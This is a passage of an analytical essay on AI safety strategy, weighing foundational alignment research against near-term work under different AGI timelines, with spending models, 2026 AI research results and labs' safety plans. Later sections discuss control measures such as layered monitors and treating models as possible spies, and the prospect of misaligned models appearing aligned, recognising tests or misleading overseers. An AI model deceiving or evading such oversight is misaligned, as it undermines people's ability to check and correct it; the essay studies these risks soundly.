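Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the bottom two rows of probabilities, which concern people's values and how well they reflect on them. These are also the least certain rows. Taylor calls her numbers there illegible guesses, and MacAskill says he feels particularly unconfident about the last one. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 ahead. They want readers to take from the note that the value of the future belongs in the calculation. Neither set of estimates is strong support for the other, because Taylor and MacAskill used the same model and had discussed it together.

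Even so, Forethought offers different advice to different people. Researchers and policy specialists who already know the field and can start immediately should probably concentrate on early arrival. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that this is the right choice if these people could reduce takeover risk by 29% to 54% more in 2027 than in 2035, which they consider plausible. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives in 2027, there will be too few skilled people to use tens of billions of dollars well, whereas a later date leaves time to build organisations and perhaps to pay for large numbers of AI researchers. For work on improving the future in ways other than reducing takeover risk, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour dates like 2045, because humanity is then more likely to have avoided a takeover.

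Growth in resources is a large part of the case for putting effort into later dates. The note puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, from which much AI safety funding comes, at 10% to 25% a year. If that growth continued from the end of 2026, the community's resources would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large by the end of 2035, but at most 1.25 times as large by the end of 2027. Other people's efforts would grow too, so each unit of effort might achieve less.

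The advice to direct workers doesn't easily apply to foundational researchers. These researchers know the field and can start immediately, but their work may not produce results by 2027, in which case they would have almost no leverage then, however neglected the problem is. Taylor and MacAskill themselves say that strategies that take a long time to produce results are most valuable on longer timelines, and that detailed plans using techniques that are ready now are most valuable on short ones.

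### Combining probability and leverage

A simple example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose AI research becomes fully automated either by the end of 2027, with probability *p*, or in 2035. A researcher could spend the next year on monitoring, which would cut takeover risk by three units in the early case and one in the late case, when the field is more crowded and her techniques are partly out of date. Or she could begin a foundational project that would achieve nothing by 2027 but cut the risk by three units in 2035. These numbers are invented. With Taylor's factor of 1.29 for the value of the future, the expected values are

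monitoring: 3*p* + 1.29(1 − *p*)

foundational project: 3 × 1.29(1 − *p*).

The two are equal when *p* is about 46%. She should choose the foundational project if *p* is lower and monitoring if it is higher. The break-even point would be 40% without an adjustment for the value of the future, and 51% with MacAskill's factor of 1.54.

Taylor and MacAskill's proposed adjustment moves the break-even point by 6 to 11 percentage points. Disagreements about the date change *p* by much more. Ord's distribution implies a *p* below 10%, while Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which suggests a *p* of about 50% or more. The break-even point also depends heavily on the researcher's opinion of foundational work. If she thinks her project would cut the risk in 2035 by only one and a half units, the break-even point falls from 46% to 18%.

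### Which dates deserve extra weight

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives further reasons to weight some dates more than their probability alone would justify. The near future is easier to predict, so plans for an early arrival are more likely to fit the circumstances. But many safety researchers are still junior and would have more influence if AI arrived later. Someone who thinks the present US administration is unusually unlikely to listen might also prefer to prepare for an arrival under a later one.

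Delaney observes that a person's overall level of pessimism can favor preparing for either early or late arrival. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AI comes early and 5% if it comes late. Four-fifths of the total risk then lies in the early case, so an optimist should concentrate on early arrival. If the chances are instead 99.9% and 80%, extra effort probably makes almost no difference in the early case but might in the late one, so a pessimist should prepare for late arrival.

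Wrongly expecting AI to arrive early is also an easier mistake to correct than wrongly expecting it to arrive late. A researcher who prepares for early arrival and finds in 2029 that AI is still far off can change her plans, but one who prepared for 2040 can't recover the lost time if AI arrives in 2028. Greenblatt thought that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful on longer ones, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. Delaney grants an exception for work that needs many years of sequential effort, which nobody can rush at the end. If Soares is right about alignment theory, that exception covers the most important research.

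On balance, Delaney suggests acting on 30th-percentile timelines, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. That date was early 2029 in Kokotajlo's March figures and is probably around 2033 in Ord's. The later date would still leave time for a five-year research project. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and says that, in theory, people should weigh the effects of their actions across every possible arrival date.

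### How a field can divide its effort

A field should divide its effort between preparing for early and late AI arrival because each additional person working on the same thing usually adds less than the one before. An individual who wants to do the most good has no general reason to split her own time this way, and should work on whichever project has the higher expected value.

Suppose that every doubling of the number of people preparing for a given date adds the same amount of good at that date. The best division then gives each date a share of people proportional to its probability multiplied by its leverage. If early arrival has a probability of 30% and twice the leverage of late arrival, the weights are 0.6 and 0.7, so about 46% of the field should prepare for early arrival and 54% for late arrival. The exact shares depend on how quickly returns diminish, but under this assumption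 every date with a real chance of occurring should have some people preparing for it.

Ord also favours specialisation. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Ord says that people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, while those with a rare chance to spend a decade building an institution or rising to influence shouldn't give it up just because AI might arrive first. Delaney thinks people at AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast.

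Ord thinks the fear of regret distorts these choices, because people imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete overnight. But a project with a 40% chance of finishing too late can still be the best choice, even if the researcher feels like a "chump" afterwards.

Whether the field needs more long-term work depends on how it divides its effort now, which nobody seems to have measured. Ord thinks that governments and academics prepare too little for early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and started betting on it, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see all their work. One reply to his essay disagreed, arguing that the field isn't well prepared for early arrival because it puts too much effort into solving alignment and too little into gaining time. On that view, a theorist and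 an engineer improving monitors could both be working on the wrong thing.

### Models of how quickly to spend

Before the recent forecasts, several people used mathematical models to study the related problem of how quickly donors should spend money on AI safety. Unspent money can earn a return and pay for more research later, but it may be useless if AGI arrives first.

Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy, built a simple model of how quickly donors should spend on research. Once a decade, donors decide how much to spend and invest the rest. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and they benefit from whatever money is left. With a median arrival date of 2050, the best spending rate in the model peaked at about 3% of their capital a year. With a median 100 years away, donors should spend nothing for the first 50 years. With a median a decade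 away, they should spend 5% a year in the first decade, then 1% to 2% if AGI still hasn't arrived. Dickens called it a toy model, but its results matched the intuition that shorter timelines call for faster spending.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, reached much higher rates. They imagine a single funder who can buy research or influence over AI developers. Together these determine how well prepared the world is, and preparedness determines the chance *Q*(*t*) that things go well if AGI arrives at time *t*. The funder maximises

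∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t* and *r* is a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly to allow for other disasters. The formula multiplies the probability of each date by how much chance of success the funder would have bought by then. Returns diminish sharply. Doubling the annual spending on research makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast.

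For 2022 to 2030, the best average spending rates were roughly:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should spend at least 5% and in some cases up to 35%. Part of the gap between their results and Dickens's is probably due to leftover money, which Dickens's donors value but which is worth nothing after AGI in Cook and Corlouer's model. Dickens also gave it no value in an earlier draft, and his best spending rates there were much higher.

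The relationship between *Q* and preparedness is S-shaped, so extra effort achieves little when preparation is very poor or very good, and most in between. The model can therefore be used to test the argument for long-term work when near-term work looks hopeless. A funder who expects AGI soon should only occasionally save money in case it arrives late. One such case requires a low chance of success now, a steep improvement within reach in a few decades, and little danger from other disasters in the meantime. The opposite bet, spending fast in case AGI comes early, can make sense when influence over AI companies fades quickly or becomes more expensive.

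The model's inputs were rough. It has around 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted as available to effective altruism belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy eighteen days after they published. In their calculations, halving the money set aside for AI safety cut the discounted chance of success from about 32% to 22%.

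The economist Philip Trammell found mistakes that he thought made the quantitative conclusions unreliable. One affected how much was worth spending in a final period when funders know that AGI is close. Cook later acknowledged the problem and said he had not recalculated the results, though the main ones assumed no such period. Trammell also pointed out that the model has only one funder, while real funders react to each other. A reader worried that spending so much so fast could damage the field's reputation, which would make some of the extra spending harmful.

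The rates in the table reflect what seemed best in 2022, when the median forecast on Metaculus was 2040. That median has since moved to November 2030. A funder who accepts the new date has about four years left, half as long as in the shortest case Cook and Corlouer considered. The direction of their advice therefore looks better now than when they gave it, even if the percentages were wrong.

### What a better forecast is worth

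If the best plan depends on the arrival date, forecasting it may be worth the effort. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to estimate the value of doing so. He compared a short distribution, with a median of 2027, to a medium one, with a median of 2039. According to his summary, a funder who moves from near certainty in the medium distribution to near certainty in the short one, and changes her spending to match, gains 40%. A funder who moves the other way gains 20%.

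Cook's worked examples give the opposite order. In the main one, switching from medium to short timelines raises the chance of success from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20%, while switching from short to medium raises it from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. He also writes that the largest gains go to people who are very confident in short timelines but mistaken. The summary probably reverses the two directions. If so, wrongly expecting AGI soon is the worse error in his model, because the funder spends money early that could have grown.

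He also found that a funder whose credence in the short distribution changes by less than 10 percentage points gains almost nothing by revising her spending, and even a move from 40% to 60% makes very little difference. This is because she can adjust gradually, and her old schedule was already close to the new best one.

A researcher choosing between two projects can't shift her effort gradually. In the earlier example with Taylor's factor, monitoring and the foundational project are equally good when *p* is 46%. If a new forecast raises *p* to 56%, monitoring becomes about a third better. But if her *p* rises from 20% to 30%, the foundational project is still better, so her choice stays the same. Better forecasts are therefore most useful to researchers who are close to switching projects.

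### What the spending models omit

These models are of little help in choosing between foundational research and existing plans, because they don't distinguish between kinds of research. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single number represents all technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. A dollar spent on a monitor adds to that number in the same way as a dollar spent on a theory of agents. Both take effect at once, so the model can't represent the main disadvantage of foundational work, which is that it takes longer to become useful.

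The model also can't represent the main advantage of foundational research, which is that it may stay useful for longer. Cook and Corlouer guess that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. But in the model, all research loses value at the same rate, about 3% a year, which would leave 43% of its value after 28 years. A theory that applied to any kind of AI might lose value much more slowly, and a technique for supervising one company's current language model might lose it much faster. To compare the two, a model would need at least two kinds of research, each with its own delay and rate of decay.

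Cook and Corlouer vary how easily people can divide research among themselves. In their model, funders should spend faster than in the default case if research is either highly parallel or highly serial. They found the serial result surprising and left it for later work. In the model, serial research becomes more expensive as knowledge accumulates, because only a few people can solve the remaining problems. Soares instead claims that some steps take 25 years no matter how much anyone pays. Cook and Corlouer's model also assumes that spending doesn't affect when AGI arrives, so it can't show whether a donor would do better to fund research or an attempt to delay AGI.

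Cook notes that the model doesn't include labour, which may be its largest omission. As Dai argued, labour can't be saved for later as money can. When a reader asked Dickens about this, he tried treating recruitment as an investment that grows by 20% a year. With a median arrival date of 2050, this implied that everyone should spend the next three decades recruiting and only then start research. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled it correctly. The result also assumes that three decades of research can be postponed until there are people recruited to do it, which Soares denies.

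## Whether AI can finish foundational research that humans begin

Under Ord's payoff rule, a 25-year research project is worthless if transformative AI arrives in year ten. This assumes that the people who start the project must also finish it. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that AI might finish it for them.

Once AI systems can do alignment research, people will need some understanding of a line of research to direct them to it. Nesov thinks even "hopelessly incomplete" agendas could be enough for this. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. He therefore considers it reasonable to prioritise work that people alone could not make practical for decades, and to take it as far as possible in the years or months before takeoff. He mainly has agent foundations and decision theory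 in mind. Monitoring AI agents and interpreting language models could be useful soon anyway, so the case for them depends less on this argument.

Ord defends slow research on the grounds that AI may arrive late. Nesov's argument would apply even to someone certain that AI will arrive early. But the argument only works if AI becomes good enough at the research before it becomes too dangerous to use, and if someone with access to it chooses to use it for the agenda. The agenda also has to point in a useful direction, and people have to be able to tell whether the results are right.

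Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads a French AI safety centre, replied to Nesov that short timelines probably still make long-term research about ten times less useful. He didn't explain the number, but four independent conditions, each with a 56% chance of being met, would produce it, since 0.56⁴ is about 0.1.

Even a tenth matters for very slow projects. On Kokotajlo's March figures, a 25-year project keeps about 10% of its value because AI might take that long to arrive. If the project also keeps a tenth of its value in the other 90% of cases, the total is

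0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19.

Foundational research then has to be about five times as good as work with immediate results, instead of ten. For someone who accepts the November dates from Lifland and colleagues, almost all the value of a 25-year project depends on AI finishing it.

### What AI proved in 2026

AI can already solve some research problems that people had failed to solve for generations. In January 2026 it was solving minor problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which people had already solved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859 (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

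Models can do more than repeat what they have read. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test built from physics problems whose answers the contributors had found but never published. Each problem would take a leading researcher about a day. In September the best models solved about 60% of them, and by November GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly 90%.

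Some of the year's results completed work that people had begun. In August OpenAI announced AI solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. One concerned quantum parallel repetition, the question of how much harder a game becomes when players who share quantum states must win many copies of it at once. The computer scientist Henry Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he spent a couple of years on the subject in graduate school and that it led to some of his proudest work.

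The proof about Yang–Mills theory is even closer to what Nesov describes. Physicists use this theory to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but nobody had proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. One strategy is to define the theory on a grid of points and show that it approaches a sensible limit as the spacing shrinks to zero. In papers from 1987 to 1989, Tadeusz Bałaban made progress on controlling the calculations as the grid gets finer, but he did not complete the construction. OpenAI announced a complete construction in October 2026. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's construction builds partly on Bałaban's work, so AI took up a line of research that people had left unfinished for 37 years. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*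 (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the five outside experts who checked the proof, complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it rests on.

Bałaban left a much better starting point than anyone has in agent foundations. His papers contain detailed theorems, and everyone in his field knew what they were trying to construct. OpenAI could also pick its successes from a large pool. In October it released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Answers to whichever problems turn out to be solvable may satisfy a mathematician, but not a safety researcher who needs the answer to a particular one.

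### AI agents doing alignment research

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine Claude agents the alignment research problem of training a capable model using only a weaker model's judgements. This stands in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the capable model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

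In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, saw how the model scored on public benchmarks, and then proposed another. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

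The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which the researchers had submitted ideas, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

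In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human-written idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. This counts against Hobbhahn's suggestion that researchers could write a hundred project proposals now for AI to carry out later. It is weaker evidence against Nesov's argument, because all the agents began by reading the published literature. When the team removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%, though this was only one run. The agents also followed the literature closely, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy built on a single published approach. Agent foundations has a small literature, so each addition to it might influence AI researchers more.

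Wen and colleagues found that human guidance helped when it was vague. Agents that were each given a different, loosely described direction did much better than agents given none, which soon converged on a few ideas. When the team instead had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. An unfinished agenda is like a vague direction because it suggests where to look but leaves the method open. But Chen and colleagues used a newer model and found no benefit from giving five agents five different human ideas, so better models may need less guidance, whether vague or specific.

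AI is also becoming good at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. For each of eight AI research tasks, a person or a model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the rest. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

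These tasks begin after someone has chosen a problem and written code to score the answers, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure how well models choose problems. When they hid the scoring code on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts invented nothing either, so the tasks probably don't require much invention.

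People seem to contribute more when the task is to decide what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports a study of AI agents creating benchmarks where humans still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. METR likewise found that none of the tests its models designed were useful. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

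### Posed problems and missing concepts

In nearly all these successes, someone had already specified what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), for example, lists Wen and colleagues' experiment among those a program could score. Much foundational research consists of working out what question to ask, and success on problems that are already defined is limited evidence that AI can do that.

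Even mathematicians can pose a slightly different question from the one they had in mind. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reported that this solved the prize problem as written, but many experts had imagined it without the force. A heavily AI-assisted proof of the unforced case followed in November.

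Douglas and colleagues met the same difficulty with Yang–Mills theory. A computer could confirm that OpenAI's formal proof was valid, but the theorem was initially a bit too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee could write them because physics and mathematics have standard definitions to compare the theory with. Agent foundations has no standard definition of an agent, so a similar committee would have much less to compare a result with.

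AI can also solve a problem without helping anyone understand it better. Wen and colleagues could still follow the methods their agents found, but they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify. Research would then no longer be about understanding. That may be tolerable for some theorems, which are true whether or not anyone understands their proofs. But a definition of agency that nobody understands would be almost useless, because people need it to decide what to look for in a real system.

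Most subjects in agent foundations include some problems that AI could attack now and others that still lack the right concept:

| Subject | Posed problem with a checkable answer | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Given a formal list of requirements, find an agent that meets them all or prove that none exists | Which requirements describe an agent that lets people correct it |
| Self-modification | Prove that a given design keeps a stated property when it builds a successor | Which properties make the successor safe |
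| Decision theory | Work out which programs will cooperate when each can read the other's code | What it means for two different agents to reason alike |
| Abstraction | Prove when two models of the same data must contain matching variables | Whether those variables are what people mean by a concept such as "tree" |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Prove how quickly a learner of this kind improves | Whether the theory describes AI systems that people will actually build |

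Almost all of the philosophical problems that concern Wei Dai are of the harder kind. Researchers don't agree on what would count as a solution to them, so an AI can't use a proof checker or a benchmark to find out whether it has made progress.

AI could still speed up the search for concepts by testing them. If a theorist proposes a definition of corrigible behaviour that permits an obviously dangerous agent, AI might find that counterexample in an afternoon, and she could discard the definition before spending a year building on it. Soares expects alignment theory to go through several flawed frameworks. Such testing might help researchers find each framework's flaws faster, but it would help less with thinking of a replacement.

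AI might eventually be able to do that too. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its construction used algebraic number theory, and Liu reports that many mathematicians consider the method novel enough for a top journal. The model evidently found a connection that generations of experts had missed. But Erdős had stated the conjecture precisely in 1946, so the model did not have to work out what to ask.

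### Who would direct AI to this research

Even if AI can do the research, someone still has to assign it. In the discussion of Nesov's post, Jurkovic argued that AI agents will pursue a research direction only if the leaders of an AI company choose it or defer to agents that do. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on making their agenda credible and getting wide agreement about how it would reduce risk, because otherwise all the work would probably be wasted.

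Jurkovic also advised researchers to have the credentials and contacts to be hired as supervisors of AI agents. For a while, agents may be very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and companies may then be eager to hire experts to supervise them. He also advised putting off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI has made engineering much easier. He noted that this can conflict with his advice about credibility, since working software often impresses people more than a theory does.

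Wentworth thought Jurkovic had misjudged who would decide how AI is used. No company had kept a large lead for long, and as long as one leading company keeps selling access to its models, outside researchers can use them on their own agendas without anyone's permission. He advised these researchers to learn to use AI researchers productively instead of trying to persuade company leaders.

Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies have far more computing power. Once AI can automate research, he expects them to use much more of it for their own projects than they sell to the public. Finishing alignment research faster doesn't help if dangerous AI arrives faster still, so he agreed with Jurkovic that someone has to convince the companies. Wentworth answered that at least five companies had plenty of computing power and that it made economic sense for some of them to keep selling models. He also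 doubted that computing power would limit safety research at all.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought companies might stop selling their best models once those models became very useful for cyberattacks or could run a business by themselves. Or they might sell them only to large, wealthy customers. If progress accelerated, a public model 90 days behind the best private one might be as far behind in ability as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

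So far, outsiders have been able to use leading models after a delay. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced its ten results from Astra, which it had not yet released. By November, the Stanford mathematician Liu and his collaborators were using GPT-6 Astra in research agents that they had made freely available. One of these agents found a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry in 20 hours, after the model alone had failed even with an expert's guidance. This supports Wentworth's advice to learn how to use AI well.

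Teixeira's point about computing power applies more to some kinds of research than others. The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment cost about $22 an hour each, which a small nonprofit could afford. A theorist who mainly needs proofs and counterexamples may not have to train any models. But OpenAI used a large swarm of agents for its Navier–Stokes proof, and few independent researchers could pay for that. A delay of up to three months would also matter much more if takeoff lasted less than a year.

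### Whether people could trust the results

Several commenters thought Nesov was assuming that AI would be both powerful and obedient. Kabir Kumar doubted that an AI able to give massive help with alignment research would have few goals of its own. Another commenter replied that current AI was not very agentic. AI has since become far better at research, but models are also becoming harder to oversee.

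In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay from April 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that "we have a real shot" at doing so, though there are many ways to fail. In a talk at Anthropic that month, he called safe automation the key question for solving alignment. He expects empirical research to be easier to automate because its results are easier for people to check, and he hopes that automating it will then help with the harder conceptual problems.

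If companies follow that order, AI will reach agent foundations late, perhaps when little time remains. One reader of Carlsmith's essay also argued that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, and they can try again after a failure. People can evaluate alignment only with judgement that may be faulty.

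An AI could mislead its users even if it isn't trying to deceive them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp research tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where there are no clear criteria and experts may disagree. People are systematically bad at judging some fuzzy tasks, including what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. If developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice.

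Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, also worry about how people would combine the results. For example, an AI might write ten papers that each give some evidence that its successor is safe. Together they would look convincing, but all ten might rest on the same mistaken assumption about how AI systems behave. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the mistake, but in alignment a company might deploy the successor before that happens.

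Foundational research could make some of this checking easier. A proof that a certain kind of agent will accept correction would replace many experiments with one argument that a computer can verify. People would still have to make the fuzzy judgment of whether the proof's assumptions hold for the actual system. They would also need the proof in formal code. Within days of releasing its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. A checking agent that Liu describes found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and OpenAI's own model had missed all of those mistakes.

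### What people should do before AI takes over

Segerie's main objection was that time spent on theory is time not spent on monitoring, interpretability or policy. He also doubted that an unfinished theory was the most valuable thing to leave for AI. The 2026 results weaken this objection where the alternative to theory is practical work that is mostly engineering, but not where it is policy or security.

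He also warned that a flawed agenda might entrench bad ideas, and suggested giving AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, human ideas did no measurable harm, but the agents could see their scores and were allowed to abandon ideas that scored poorly. An AI working on the definition of agency would have no score, so a bad starting point could mislead it for much longer.

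Segerie's last worry was that theorists might like Nesov's argument because it lets them carry on as before. The warning is fair, though people who build monitors also have an interest in believing that monitors matter. Theorists can guard against this bias by asking whether the argument would change anything they do.

AI has become so good at long proofs that Jurkovic's reason for postponing engineering now applies to them too. A theorist who expects AI to take over the research within a few years should probably spend less time proving theorems and more time turning vague questions into precise ones. She could also record why earlier definitions failed and write tests that any new definition has to pass. A commenter on Nesov's post similarly suggested that the most important things to have ready are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it could ultimately work.

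Another commenter compared the situation to research on ageing. AI may one day discover how to slow ageing, but it can't go back and collect the decades of observations it would need, so people should be collecting them now. In agent foundations, AI may be similarly unable to supply human expertise at the last minute. Douglas and colleagues had spent their careers on the subject of OpenAI's theorem, so they noticed that it was too weak. Very few people could spot such a weakness in a theory of agents, and newcomers would need years of study first.

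## Whether existing safety plans are good enough to rely on

A researcher's opinion of the best existing plan can matter more than her timelines. If she trusts the plan, she can help carry it out whether AGI is two years away or twenty. She can't rely on it in either case if she thinks it has a fatal gap.

| | The plan is adequate | The plan has a fatal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Finish the measures quickly and get every leading company to adopt them | Try to delay dangerous AI, and prepare questions that AI might help answer |
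| Long timelines | Put the same measures in place at a normal pace and update them as AI changes | Do foundational research until there is a better plan |

The two cells on the left differ mainly in urgency. In the two on the right, the date determines whether there is already time to find a better plan or someone must gain that time first.

Most people are unsure which column they are in. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a probability *a* that the plan will be enough if companies carry it out fully. Practical work makes full implementation slightly more likely, which only matters if the plan is enough. A foundational project makes it slightly more likely that someone finds what is missing. That only matters if the plan is not enough and the project finishes before AGI, which has probability *s*. If the two kinds of work are equally effective when needed, the foundational project is better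 when

(1 − *a*) × *s* > *a*.

| Chance that the plan is enough | Chance of finishing in time that a foundational project needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11% |
| 20% | more than 25% |
| 30% | more than 43% |
| 40% | more than 67% |
| 50% or higher | no chance is high enough |

A five-year project begun in March 2026 had about an 80% chance of finishing in time under Ord's distribution, and a 37% to 50% chance under Kokotajlo's. Their disagreement changes the choice only for someone who thinks the plan has roughly a 30% to 44% chance of being enough. The November dates from Lifland and colleagues make a bigger difference. If those dates leave the project a 5% chance of finishing in time, only someone who gives the plan less than about a 5% chance of being enough should start the project.

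This calculation leaves out measures that reduce the risk even if the plan as a whole falls short. Including them would strengthen the case for practical work. A foundational project may also fail for reasons of its own. But the calculation shows why two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably choose different work.

### Google DeepMind's plan

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, made up of measures the company could quickly add to its existing training methods. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, still puts the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported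 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

The plan covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its first defence against misalignment is training, but people may be unable to judge the work of such a system, much as most people could not judge a move by AlphaGo. One proposal is to have two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other should expose it.

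If training fails, the second defence is to treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. The company limits what the model can reach and watches what it does. One monitor checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a more capable monitor that costs more to run. In *Google DeepMind has a plan to protect itself*, Kahn (2026) describes a June 2026 addition that assumes some of the company's AI agents will be misaligned.

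Google DeepMind already carries out parts of its safety plan, such as testing its models for dangerous abilities and adding protections when it finds them. But Shah and colleagues say that methods for reading a model's internals cannot yet detect a misaligned model that is trying to appear aligned. It is also unclear how to show that training has covered enough of the situations a model will face. Shah and colleagues leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work, and they expect AI to take over more safety tasks if progress accelerates.

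They call the whole document a research agenda with many open problems. They also think longer-term bets are worth investing in, and their first example is agent foundations. So foundational research has a place in the plan, though outside the company's main effort.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from the company's current models, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and another called Model 2, is low. The report focuses more on these models than on planning for much stronger AI. If Anthropic's 2025 forecast of Nobel-level AI by early 2027 is right, the company has almost no time left to develop new methods.

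The argument about misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases the latter claim on its experience with earlier models and its own alignment tests. The argument depends heavily on such misalignment being absent, because the company thinks its defences would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it did exist.

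The defences include security for the model's weights, closed test environments, reviews of code changes and automated monitoring, some of which happens after the model has acted. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that a model's abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as it gets larger, or that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Evidence about one model isn't enough to draw conclusions about its successor, so the company has to make its case again for each new model.

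In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls seeing results in mid-2023 that convinced him people would build machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within his lifetime. According to a commentary with the same title by Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki expects AI to take over much of its own improvement, starting within a few years, says OpenAI will hold back further scaling when necessary, and wants international coordination to enforce formal safety standards.

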